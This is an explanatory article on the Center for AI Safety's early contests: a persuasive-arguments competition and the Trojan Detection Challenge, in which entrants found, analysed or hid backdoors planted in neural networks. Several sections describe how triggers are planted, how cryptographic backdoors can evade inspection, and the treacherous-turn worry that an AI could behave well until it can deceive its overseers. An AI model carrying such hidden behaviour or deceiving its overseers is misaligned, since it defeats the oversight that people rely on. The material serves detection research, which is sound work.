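# The Center for AI Safety's early contests: the AI Safety Arguments Competition and the Trojan Detection Challenge

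## Why the Center for AI Safety ran contests

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a San Francisco nonprofit that works on the risk that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher from the University of California, Berkeley, leads it. In 2022 and 2023 CAIS held several small prize contests. The AI Safety Arguments Competition paid for short written arguments for taking AI risk seriously. The Trojan Detection Challenge, held twice, paid for methods of finding malicious behaviour that someone has hidden inside a neural network, a type of program that learns its task from examples. CAIS counted these contests as field-building, which means increasing the number and quality of people who research a subject, rather than as research.

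In 2022 CAIS was still hiring a chief of staff and an operations manager. Oliver Z, a member of its staff, wrote in the job advertisement that CAIS wanted the case for AI risk to be common knowledge in machine learning and a good share of the field to take up safety problems. CAIS offered writing prizes to spread the arguments and technical prizes to get people working on the problems.

CAIS had some reason to think that neither would happen without help. In 2021 Hendrycks and three co-authors had published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (ML is machine learning), a list of research problems for academics. Hendrycks later explained that much of that audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future), so the paper mostly left out the main motive for working on the problems. This approach can recruit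 people to a problem without telling them why the recruiter cares about it.

### The case for a contest

The worry behind the Trojan Detection Challenge is that an AI system might behave well while it is weak and people can correct it, then stop behaving well once it has the power to get away with it. Writers on AI risk call this a treacherous turn. Stated that way, the problem gives a graduate student nothing concrete to work on. There is no system to examine and no agreed measure of success, so people who disagree about the best approach have no way to settle the matter.

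Machine learning tends to advance when somebody supplies those missing pieces. For years, computer vision researchers competed to lower their error rate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and several techniques they developed spread to quite different kinds of data. A shared dataset with an automatic score lets strangers compare their methods directly and spot small gains to build on. A contest for persuasive writing needs human judges, who are slower and more expensive and disagree with one another.

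The organisers therefore looked for a small, present-day problem that resembled the larger question of whether an AI could deceive us. On the official site of the Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), they called trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a network, the closest modern analogue of a treacherous turn. A trojaned network behaves normally until something triggers the hidden behaviour. Entrants can be given a set of networks and asked which half are trojaned, and a server can mark their answers because the correct ones are known.

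Trojans may be a poor stand-in for treacherous turns. In the contest, the organisers plant the bad behaviour themselves and know exactly what it is. A treacherous turn would arise in training without anyone planting it, if it arose at all, and might leave quite different traces in the network. A method could therefore top the leaderboard and be useless for detecting treacherous turns. The organisers also had a reason for choosing trojans that does not depend on the analogy. People download trained networks from public libraries, and an attacker can upload a trojaned one there. Nobody knew whether attackers or defenders had the advantage, and a contest between them is a sensible way to find out.

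A contest can also give a topic academic standing. NeurIPS, which hosted the challenge, is one of the main machine-learning conferences, and a place on its competition programme gives a topic more credibility than a nonprofit's website does. First-place teams could also co-author a paper on the results and give a talk at the conference, and many academics value publications more than a share of the $50,000 in prize money. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) has nineteen authors, some of them from the winning teams.

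The contests also reached people whom CAIS might have missed through hiring. A job at CAIS meant working full-time and in person in San Francisco, whereas a contest entrant needed to register and have some spare weeks, and did not have to hold any view about AI risk. The organisers offered $100 in computing credits to student teams that could not otherwise take part. They also forbade entrants to train extra networks from scratch, since that would have favoured whoever had the most computing power. One of the winning teams came from Exness, an online currency broker where a recruiter for safety researchers would be unlikely to look. Keeping such people in the subject is harder than reaching them, and the design of a leaderboard does not ensure that they stay.

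Methods in machine learning also go out of date quickly. Much of what specialists knew about language processing before 2018 was of little use a few years later. Someone who wanted to make AI safer in 2008 had little chance of devising an algorithm that would still matter in 2022, but could have attracted students to the problem who would be professors by then. This is a reason to spend money on people and datasets rather than on any one technique, and a contest brings in some of both.

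Contests are also cheap. In a later model of its programmes, the Center for AI Safety put the whole budget of a Trojan Detection Challenge at $65,000, compared with $500,000 to fund one talented scientist to study trojans for a year. The comparison somewhat overstates the contest's advantage, because an entrant may spend only two weeks on the subject.

### The prizes

The table lists the main prizes that CAIS ran or backed from 2022 on. Two of them were for benchmarks, which are standard tests that researchers use to score and compare AI systems.

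| Contest | Date | Task | Prize pool | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Arguments Competition | 2022 | Write short arguments that AI risk is real | $20,000 | FTX Future Fund |
| Explainer bounty | From 2022 | Explain AI safety to the public | $20,000 | FTX Future Fund, then another source |
| Adversarial Robustness Prizes, ECCV conference | 2022 | Write a paper on models that withstand unforeseen attacks | $30,000 | FTX Future Fund (pledge) |
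| Trojan Detection Challenge | July–November 2022 | Detect and analyse trojans in image classifiers, or build ones that evade detection | $50,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| ML Safety Workshop awards, NeurIPS | 2022 | Write a paper on safety, or discuss how one's paper bears on catastrophic risk | $100,000 | Probably Open Philanthropy |
| Prizes for benchmark ideas | Late 2022 | Propose new benchmarks for safety | $500,000 announced | Unclear |
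| Trojan Detection Challenge, language-model edition | July–November 2023 | Find the triggers of trojans in a language model, or provoke behaviour it was trained to avoid | $30,000 | Unclear |
| SafeBench | March 2024–April 2025 | Build a benchmark for AI safety | $250,000 | Schmidt Sciences |

The 2023 prize pool was almost certainly $30,000 in total, not four times that. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023), the listing on the website that hosted the contest, shows $30,000 against each of its four entries for that year, but CodaLab's four entries for 2022 each show $50,000, which was the whole pool. The task had also moved from image classifiers to language models, as NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023) explains.

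These contests offered little money compared with others at the time. The ML Safety Newsletter, a CAIS publication, advertised the first trojan challenge in an issue that also listed a $250,000 prize for finding tasks on which larger language models do worse and $625,000 for systems that forecast world events. The FTX Future Fund was offering up to $1,500,000 for a single piece of work that changed its mind about the future of AI.

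The workshop awards were the most direct attempt to connect the technical work to the arguments about AI risk. Half of the $100,000 went to the best papers, on topics such as making systems withstand attack or detecting unexpected behavior. CAIS set aside the other $50,000 for papers that discussed their relevance to reducing catastrophic or existential risk from AI. Researchers could add this discussion in an appendix without changing the research itself, though they could also write it for the money without believing it. A year earlier, Hendrycks had thought that much of the same audience did not welcome such discussion.

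The Center for AI Safety opened SafeBench on 25 March 2024 to reward people for creating the safety tests that leaderboards are built on. It offered three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000, and required every entry to separate safety clearly from capabilities, meaning how able a system is in general. The rule makes sense because if a more capable model automatically scores higher on a "safety" test, a contest built on that test rewards people for making AI more powerful.

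The contest received nearly a hundred entries, according to *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, the 2025 issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that announced the winners. One first prize went to Cybench, a set of forty professional-level hacking exercises that the American and British government AI safety institutes and the AI company Anthropic had already used to test models. Another went to BackdoorLLM, which measures trojan attacks on language models. Poser, a runner-up, contains 324 pairs of language models. In each pair, one model is consistently well-behaved and the other only pretends to be, and the task is to tell them apart by their internals. This is much closer to the treacherous turn than a planted trojan is. It is hard to say how much of this work the prize caused, because the rules admitted any benchmark released after the opening date, including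 ones already written up as papers. Some of the winners would surely have existed without it.

### Who paid

The writing contests drew on money from the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund attached to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund launched in February 2022 and took the unusual approach of giving more than a hundred outside "regrantors" budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars each. A regrantor proposed a grant, and the fund's staff checked it mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually answering within 72 hours. The FTX Future Fund (2022) reported that regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million by mid-June. Such a system could easily fund a $20,000 contest.

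FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the fund collapsed too. CAIS kept the explainer bounty going with money from another source, and Oliver Z told someone who asked that it had been awarding prizes throughout. At least one other contest lost its funding "due to the FTX Collapse", he wrote.

Sources name two different funders for the first Trojan Detection Challenge's prizes. The FTX Future Fund listed a $50,000 regrant for them in June 2022, the exact size of the prize pool. But the organisers named Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, as their sponsor on the contest's site, and Mazeika and colleagues thank it for providing the prize fund. Open Philanthropy describes a grant of $1,433,000 to CAIS, mostly for a fellowship for philosophers, that also supported prizes for safety competitions at NeurIPS 2022. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS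 Prizes* (2023) dates that grant to February 2023, three months after the contest closed.

So Open Philanthropy paid for the prizes. The Future Fund's listing looks like an earlier pledge, which Open Philanthropy probably took over when the fund collapsed within days of the contest's end. This is an inference from dates and amounts, but it fits with another part of the February grant, which covered a workshop on adversarial robustness, the ability of a model to withstand deliberate attack. The Future Fund's June list includes $30,000 for prizes at a workshop on the same subject, so Open Philanthropy may have taken over several of the fund's commitments at once.

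By then, Open Philanthropy was supporting CAIS as a whole. It made a general grant of $5,160,000, apparently in November 2022, the month FTX collapsed. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* (2023) records another of $4,025,729 in April 2023. In October 2023, Open Philanthropy (2023) gave a last $1,866,559, an "exit grant" meant to cover about a year of operations. With the February grant, the total was roughly $12.5 million in twelve months. The contest prizes were very small by comparison. When CAIS opened SafeBench five months after the exit grant, the prize money came from Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy.

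### What a trojan is

A trojan, also called a backdoor, is behaviour that someone has secretly planted in a neural network. It stays dormant until the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger.

An attacker can plant a trojan in a network that classifies handwritten digits by altering its example images before training. The attacker adds the same small patch of pixels to some of the images and labels each of them 8, whatever digit it shows. The network still learns to classify ordinary digits, since most of its examples are labeled correctly, but it also learns to classify any digit with the patch as an 8. It will classify an ordinary 3 correctly, but label the same image 8 once the patch is added. Mazeika and colleagues use an example of this kind. The 8 is the target label, the fixed class that the trojan forces. A network with no planted trojan is a clean network.

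Let *f* be the network, *x* an image of the digit *y*, and *T*(*x*) the same image with the patch on it. For nearly every image, *f*(*x*) = *y*, as in a clean network, but *f*(*T*(*x*)) = 8.

Ordinary testing will not reveal the trojan, because the test images have no patch and the network classifies them correctly. Trying every possible patch is impractical. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels, a common size for digit datasets, a black-and-white patch of five by five pixels can have 2²⁵ patterns in 576 positions, or about 19 billion possibilities for that patch size alone. An attacker also doesn't need to tamper with anyone's training data. He can train the network himself, which gives him more control over the trojan, and upload it to a public library such as Hugging Face. Anyone who downloads it has the complete network and perhaps some ordinary images of digits, but no example of the trigger.

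## The AI Safety Arguments Competition, 2022

In the spring of 2022, before its trojan contest, CAIS offered $20,000 for short arguments that AI risk is real and important. People could enter by commenting on the announcement on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the thinking about AI risk first appeared, or on the Effective Altruism Forum, which has many of the same readers. There was no limit on entries, and if two were nearly identical, the earlier one normally got the credit. The contest closed on 27 May.

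An entry could be a paragraph of any length or a one-liner of at most 25 words, which could be a slogan instead of a full sentence. Entrants could also copy or adapt someone else's words if they cited the source, and CAIS said it might pay both the original author and the person who found the passage. This makes sense if the aim was to build a good collection rather than to get new writing.

CAIS had three audiences in mind and doubted that one argument could easily serve them all. It expected policymakers to know little about recent machine learning and to care about its effects on society. It expected technology executives to know what the latest systems could do but not how they worked, and to want to know which projects to fund and whom to hire. Machine-learning researchers would understand the technology well, but some had probably already heard about existential risk and done nothing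 about it, so a good argument for them might have to include what to research differently.

The organisers would judge entries on effectiveness and soundness, and they barred misleading arguments. Winners had to put their text in the public domain because CAIS planned to use the best of it in summaries and outreach. Effectiveness is hard to judge without knowing what a reader will do with an argument. For example, one of CAIS's sample one-liners was Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will become "the ruler of the world", which a policymaker may well remember and take as a reason for their country to build AI faster.

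### The entries

One entry, labelled for policymakers, noted that people had said computers would never beat the best chess player, and then the best Go player. It said people now call AI safety a future problem that the labs can handle, and asked whether the reader would sit down with Garry Kasparov and Lee Sedol and "take that bet". The argument suits policymakers because it needs no technical knowledge and ends on a decision they face, whether to leave AI safety to companies. But it only shows that AI progress surprises people. A program that wins at Go harms nobody, and the entry gives no reason to think a more capable one would be harmful.

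Another entry described Starsky Robotics, a driverless-truck company that closed in 2020. Its founder complained that investors had shown no interest in a large improvement in safety and preferred competitors whose trucks could change lanes automatically. An executive would recognise the situation at once, and the story explains why a company might neglect safety without anyone wishing harm. However, it relies on the account of a founder whose company had just failed and who had reason to blame the investors.

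In a third, the author asked how willing the reader would be to take a pill from a pile of 100 if five were poison, and compared this with crowd forecasts of about a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and 2.5% for extinction. The comparison works on people who think that only those expecting doom need to worry. However, nobody has any reason to swallow a random pill, so even one poisoned pill would be too many. People build AI because they expect great benefits from it, and a technology executive would immediately notice that the comparison leaves this out.

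Some entries would probably have backfired with the audience they seemed to address. "Your next line of code could be the last breath on earth" is short and memorable, but programmers know it isn't true of the code they are writing.

### The results

The contest drew more than 800 entries. Twenty-nine volunteers made a first selection, which staff reviewed and fact-checked. In August, the Center for AI Safety published roughly the top tenth of entries in a spreadsheet. Many of the winning arguments came from existing work.

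Split among about 80 winners, $20,000 would average $250 each. CAIS had first planned on 20 to 40 winners, who would have averaged $500 to $1,000 each. It divided the money unevenly, so some winners probably received much less than $250.

The spreadsheet was unranked, and one reader asked for the arguments in order of effectiveness. An organiser replied that CAIS lacked the data to rank the top 80 or so accurately, and that the right order would depend on the audience. CAIS had also tried sorting the arguments into categories, but gave up because so many belonged in several. However, CAIS had named its audiences in advance and could have ranked the arguments separately for each. A ranking for policymakers would help someone preparing a talk for legislators choose among them.

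By August, CAIS also described the competition's purpose more modestly, writing that the main intention had been to compile "a collection of points to riff on in other work". It asked people who wanted to use the arguments in public outreach to consider contacting it first, since outreach can backfire when the speaker does not know the audience.

### Persuasion and truth

The contest had already caused an argument by then. A LessWrong user complained under the announcement that CAIS was paying for arguments "explicitly optimized to be convincing (rather than true)", would pay for only one side, and was asking for one-liners. He granted that the contest might be worth running anyway, but he wanted such projects to carry a mild stigma so that people would undertake them only when they were clearly worthwhile.

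An organiser replied that CAIS would not accept misleading arguments and was looking for "the subset of sound arguments that are also effective". This answers only part of the complaint, because a collection of true arguments can still mislead if they are all chosen from one side. In court this does little damage, since the judge knows that the other side will speak too, but a policymaker who reads a good paragraph about AI risk may not look for counterarguments.

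Other users defended the contest, arguing that if the world may be ending and careful reasoning has failed to persuade people, it is rational to try ordinary persuasion. One added that most movements have people who write their slogans, and that this contest was unusual in doing so openly. A critic answered that this reasoning would excuse anything movements commonly do, including expelling dissenters. The critic was right, but the openness had some value because anyone could read the entries on the forum and challenge them.

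Several people suggested ways to fix the contest. One proposed giving half the money to the best arguments *against* worrying about AI. An opponent said that CAIS would then be buying rhetoric for the other side, and that the two halves might cancel out. The reply was that they would cancel out only if being right gave an argument no advantage, and that if AI really is dangerous, the arguments for that conclusion should be better. An organiser, speaking personally, thought that good reasoning did not require treating both sides equally, and said that CAIS wanted material for outreach, not a debate about whether the risk was real. The organiser offered to discuss opening the contest to both sides, but all the arguments CAIS eventually rewarded were for the importance of AI safety.

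Another suggestion was to pay for refutations of the entries. Someone objected that the goal was to spread the truth, not to find it. This assumes that the entries were true, which refutations would test. Refutations would also have helped CAIS's outreach by preparing speakers for objections, such as one an executive might think of within a minute of hearing the argument about the pills.

The original objector would have preferred a contest for fast, memorable communication, which is harder to grade than persuasion. Persuasion can be measured by asking people how seriously they take AI risk before and after showing them the argument. To measure communication, one user proposed testing whether readers could afterwards answer multiple-choice questions as a person worried about AI would. Readers can pass such a test while still disagreeing, so it rewards clear explanations and gives little credit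 to slogans. It would work badly for readers who lose interest before they understand the view.

LessWrong's moderators took the announcement off the site's front page, which they reserve for posts meant to explain rather than persuade. They had sometimes made exceptions for prizes, and one moderator said the move was not a judgement on whether the contest did more good than harm.

An organisation that wants to build a research field faces a further problem. In a later discussion of outreach to researchers, one commenter feared that people won over by arguments that do not track the truth would never do useful research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. A slogan can be enough to get a politician to vote for a good law, but it does little to prepare a researcher to choose problems or notice when an approach is failing.

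### Testing the arguments

CAIS had promised to test the arguments on each of the three audiences after the contest and collect feedback. The results post describes the volunteers' selection and the fact-checking but no such test, and its remark about lacking data for a ranking suggests that little testing had been done. CAIS does not appear to have published any test since. The work involved may be part of the reason. Showing 80 arguments to 30 people from each audience would take 7,200 readings, many of them by busy officials and executives. But showing a dozen arguments to 30 machine-learning researchers would take only 360, which seems manageable for an organisation about to run a contest at NeurIPS.

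Other people did test AI safety materials, though not the winning entries. For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) gave eight introductions to AI safety, about three and a half hours of essays and talks, to about 28 machine-learning researchers drawn at random from authors at three leading conferences. The researchers rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative they found it. They preferred technical pieces by other machine-learning researchers, above all a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard ranked near the bottom and Joe Carlsmith's talk on AI systems that seek power ranked last, though both are favourites among people already worried about AI. Common complaints were that the materials were too philosophical, too speculative or too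 focused on fear and existential risk.

The exact order means little. A commenter calculated that the gap in how much people liked the first- and second-placed pieces, 5.7 against 5.4, could easily be chance (p = 0.29). Second place went to a talk by Gates, and the researchers knew who had written each piece. Several readers also raised a more basic problem, that the researchers may simply have liked the pieces that made weaker claims. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and do not claim that AI could end humanity, while Cotra and Carlsmith argue for the danger directly. Gates and Burns did not ask whether anyone had changed their mind.

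For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and randomly assigned each of them one short reading. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, included for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as that catastrophic risks are overstated. They found Russell's text the most convincing, but no reading changed their views by a statistically significant amount.

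This survey is the closest anyone has come to the test that CAIS promised for researchers, and its results are discouraging for the idea of winning them over with a paragraph, but not conclusive. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the survey could have missed a modest effect. Field also found that the experts who knew least about AI safety concepts tended to worry least, and suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than disagreement. If so, reading about the subject should reduce their scepticism. It hardly did here, but a few minutes of reading may be too little, and longer contact may do more. Gates had earlier interviewed about 100 AI researchers about the arguments for AI risk. When asked five or six months later, 51% said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

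Members of the public are not much easier to persuade. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (2024), AI Impacts, a small research group, asked Americans how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or something close to it, showed them one argument, and asked again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy that said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and people rated it the third most compelling.

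In an earlier round of the same poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. So CAIS had a practical reason not to pay for both sides, at least if it wanted higher estimates. But an argument that persuades people only until they read the counterarguments is of little use, since policymakers will hear the counterarguments from somebody. The poll was small and informal, and the drop might have been smaller if each counterargument had come with a reply.

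The argument from expert opinion did worst. It cited experts who put the chance of extinction at perhaps 5%, while the initial estimates of the people polled averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. One reader suggested that the low figure had pulled their estimates down. If that is right, the entry about the poisoned pills, which also uses a 5% figure, could make some people less worried.

The choice of subject seems to matter too. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, who repeatedly saw four at a time and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. The study measured which messages people preferred and did not test whether they would act. It also does not show that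 CAIS chose the wrong subject, since someone who signs a petition about jobs may still have no interest in extinction.

Trippenbach and colleagues consider CAIS's own statement of May 2023 the most successful attempt to draw public attention to the risk of extinction from AI. The statement called for making that risk a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At 22 words, it was short enough to have qualified as a one-liner in the competition. Its success surely owed more to the hundreds of researchers and executives who signed it than to its wording. Even so, internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low afterwards.

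An hour of argument can shift people's views somewhat. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and then answered a moderator's objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared 89 listeners' answers before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would destroy or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 listeners who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The talk's true effect may be smaller than six points, because there was no control group, the audience had chosen to come, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. The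 shift was still much larger than what a single paragraph achieved in the AI Impacts poll.

Some critics worry that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About Artificial Intelligence Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025) and found that people stayed concerned about present harms after reading dramatic warnings. Their three experiments had more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digital research programme of Zurich's universities. The finding removes one objection to spreading such arguments, but none of these studies tested policymakers or technology executives, two of CAIS's three intended audiences.

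### The explainer bounty

CAIS had planned to follow the contest about a month later with another for longer "executive summaries" of AI risk. Instead, when it announced the results on 4 August 2022, it also announced a bounty for explainers, with up to ten awards of $2,000 each and a deadline of 31 December. According to the Center for AI Safety's *$20K in Bounties for AI Safety Public Materials*, entries had to make sense to someone who had never read a book or technical paper on the subject. They could be videos, podcasts or infographics as well as writing, and CAIS expected most winners to take less than half an hour to get through.

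The bounty was closer to what the critics of the first contest had wanted. An explainer had to draw on several sources and digest existing research, which left room for difficulties and doubts that don't fit in a one-liner. CAIS still wanted material for outreach, and said it would roughly base awards on whether it would want to use the piece itself. It judged entries as they arrived, so a good piece did not have to wait for the deadline or beat every other entry.

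One reader thought the pay was too low, because an excellent explainer could take more than 100 hours, so a winner would earn less than $20 an hour and everyone else would earn nothing. Another asked where the pieces would appear, since an article for a news site and a report for a think tank need different writing. The Center for AI Safety replied that it might help publish some of them but did not guarantee it. It expected the best pieces to suit either machine-learning researchers or intelligent people who knew no machine learning, and hoped that others would later adapt them for particular readers.

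While the bounty was still open, an organiser promised to post the results in January. Someone later asked on LessWrong whether the results had appeared, but seems to have received no answer. CAIS does not appear to have published a list of winners.

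## The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022

The first Trojan Detection Challenge opened in July 2022, seven weeks after the writing contest closed. Its organisers wanted to know how hard it is to find a trojan, or hidden behaviour, in a neural network when someone has designed it to evade detection. They saw trojans as a small-scale model of the treacherous turn. They thought a future AI system might deceive people without malice, because deception helped it reach its goals or win approval.

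American government researchers started TrojAI, a series of trojan-detection contests, in 2019. By 2022 the best detectors caught standard trojans fairly reliably, but few people had tested them on trojans built to evade detection. In April 2022, four computer scientists proved that some backdoors cannot be detected at all, assuming that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem.

### The undetectable backdoor

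In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a network for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate network but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few small details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. It could sell this service to applicants.

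One way to build such a backdoor uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company builds a signature check into the network so that its decision changes whenever the small details of an application contain a valid signature. If the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions, it would have to forge a signature to find even one application that triggers the backdoor. But if the bank could examine the network itself, it might notice the signature check.

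Goldwasser and colleagues also found a way to hide a backdoor from someone who has the complete network and its training data. The company trains the network in the normal way and tampers only with the random numbers that the training method uses. To tell these numbers from untampered ones, the bank would have to solve a problem that no known program can solve in a reasonable time. The proof covers two simple types of network, both relying on a single layer of randomly chosen features. It is an open question whether the same can be done to the deeper networks that people mostly use.

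AI systems made several discoveries about hard mathematical problems in the autumn of 2026, but none has so far overturned the theorem's assumptions. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems, which could include signature schemes. But they said the weaknesses do not affect the American government's new standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. An attacker could instead build the backdoor with a signature scheme from those standards.

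For one of the two simple types of network, the proof relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic published a new quantum attack on structured lattices, whose points follow an extra algebraic pattern, but the backdoor relies on unstructured ones. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices and that some of its results strengthen the case for them. Goldwasser also writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that unstructured lattices are no weaker than before, though she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

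For the other type, the proof relies on the planted clique problem. In one example, a coin toss decides whether each pair among 10,000 people are friends, and then everyone in a secretly chosen group is made friends with everyone else in it. Chance alone will almost never produce a group of mutual friends larger than about 27, so checking every possible group would reveal a planted group of 40. But nobody knows a fast method that finds planted groups much smaller than 100, the square root of 10,000. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, sped up the search for groups near that size, but not for much smaller ones.

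In October 2026 OpenAI refuted a famous assumption of this kind, the exponential time hypothesis, which is a conjecture about how slowly any program must solve a logic problem called 3-SAT. The backdoor theorem did not rely on it, and the new algorithm is still far from fast. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) sets out its running time, which grows more quickly than any polynomial. But many theorists had built on the conjecture, so its refutation is a reason to trust the remaining assumptions a little less.

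The theorem also has less to do with ordinary trojans than its title suggests. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (October 2026), Kaneko proved that an attacker who only mislabels training examples cannot get this kind of protection. For the trojan to work, the network has to learn from the attacker's examples which inputs contain the trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples could learn this too by repeating the same training. But this helps only a defender who already has examples of the trigger, and the contest's entrants had none.

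The contest could test whether trojans that people plant by ordinary training are hard to find. Each of its trojans had one fixed trigger, whereas a signature backdoor needs a different change for each input, so the contest could not test the theorem directly.

### Data, tracks and rules

Entrants had to classify whole neural networks, rather than the images or sentences used in most machine-learning contests. Mazeika and colleagues trained 8,000 networks, which took up more than 60 gigabytes. The networks were small image classifiers for handwritten digits, traffic signs and two collections of everyday objects and animals. The organisers left out language models because nobody had yet explored hard-to-detect trojans in them.

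In the detection track, entrants had to identify which of 3,000 networks were trojaned. Half were, and the organisers split the 3,000 equally into training, practice and test sets. The training set had 250 labelled networks for each of the four kinds of images. The triggers were either small patches or faint patterns over the whole image. The organisers had designed the trojaned networks to resemble clean ones.

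In two analysis tracks, entrants worked with networks they knew to be trojaned. They tried to identify the target label in one track and the position and shape of the trigger patch in the other. In a fourth track, entrants built trojaned networks and tried to hide them from existing detectors. The organisers planned a final round after these four tracks closed, in which entrants would try to detect a new set of trojaned networks made with the best hiding method.

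The organisers trusted entrants to obey the ban on training extra networks, but they required winners to hand over their code and checked it. They also barred the use of accidental clues, such as counters that the training software leaves behind. Entrants could use anything they calculated from a network's trained weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. They could submit five sets of answers a day for the practice networks but only five in total for the test networks, so they could not find the right answers by repeated guessing.

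First place paid $10,000 in the detection track, $5,000 in each of the other three main tracks and $3,000 in the final round. The first, second and third prizes listed on the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Prizes* page total $45,500. Special awards of $500 probably account for most of the remaining $4,500 in the pool. One was for the best method that used fewer than 50 training networks, and another was for the best team that had received one of the $100 computing grants. The organisers could not send money to Russia, but Russian winners could still co-author the paper on the results.

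In all, 193 teams joined, 70 of them submitted something, and the organisers received 1,210 submissions.

### How the scoring worked

A detector gives each network a score for how suspicious it looks. Suppose it gives two trojaned networks 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean ones 0.6 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair a trojaned network with a clean one, and the trojaned network has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6. The AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the trojaned network scores higher, here 3/4, or 75%. Calculating it doesn't require choosing a score above which a network is flagged, so detectors that use different scales are easy to compare.

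The organisers scored predictions of a trigger's location by intersection over union (IoU), which divides the overlap of the predicted and true regions by the total area they cover. Suppose the trigger is a square of six by six pixels, and an entrant predicts a square of the same size but two pixels too far right and two too low. The squares overlap in 4 × 4 = 16 pixels and together cover 36 + 36 − 16 = 56, so this small error reduces the IoU from 100% to 16/56, or about 29%.

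### The results

| Track | Measure | Best entry | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | AUROC | 99.98% (Exness) | 73.7% |
| Target label | Accuracy | 98.6% (HRI) | 55.7% |
| Trigger location | IoU | 28.4% (HRI) | 6.6% |
| Hiding trojans (lower is better) | Highest AUROC of three detectors | 49.3% (Di Tang) | 73.9% |
| Final round | AUROC | 100% (Di Tang and IUB) | 60.3% |

The detection test set had 500 trojaned and 500 clean networks, which makes 250,000 trojaned-clean pairs. The best baseline, a well-known detector called Neural Cleanse, got about 66,000 of these pairs wrong, while the team from Exness got about 50 wrong. In the target-label track, the winning team named the wrong label for 14 of 1,000 networks, compared with 443 for the baseline.

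Entrants did much worse at finding the trigger itself. The winning IoU was 28.4%, about what the two squares above would score, but this is an average and could also come from some good predictions and many poor ones. Mazeika and colleagues report that the winner's predictions overlapped the true patch most of the time. A perfect score may be impossible, because a network can respond to patterns that nobody meant to plant, though the organisers tried to prevent this. By the end of the contest, people could nearly always tell that one of these networks had a trojan and what the trojan did, but often could not say exactly what triggered it.

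### How the winning detectors worked

Many teams searched for the trigger. In this approach, which Neural Cleanse uses, a program looks for a small change that makes the network assign a given label to almost any image, and repeats the search for every label. If an unusually small change works for one label, that label is probably the trojan's target. The PurdueRutgers team combined two later versions of this method and came second in both analysis tracks, scoring 96.2% for the target label and an IoU of 28.1%.

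The Exness team used a simpler method in the detection track. For each layer of a network, it calculated a few summary statistics of the weights, which are numbers such as an average or a maximum. The team combined the statistics from all the layers into one short list per network, then fitted simple statistical models to predict from the list whether the network was trojaned. This part of the method did not involve running the network on images or searching for a trigger. It worked well on three of the four kinds of networks, but not on those for traffic signs, which had a different design.

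In the final round, a team called IUB also worked directly from the weights. It treated them as a long sequence and used a deep neural network designed for time-series data.

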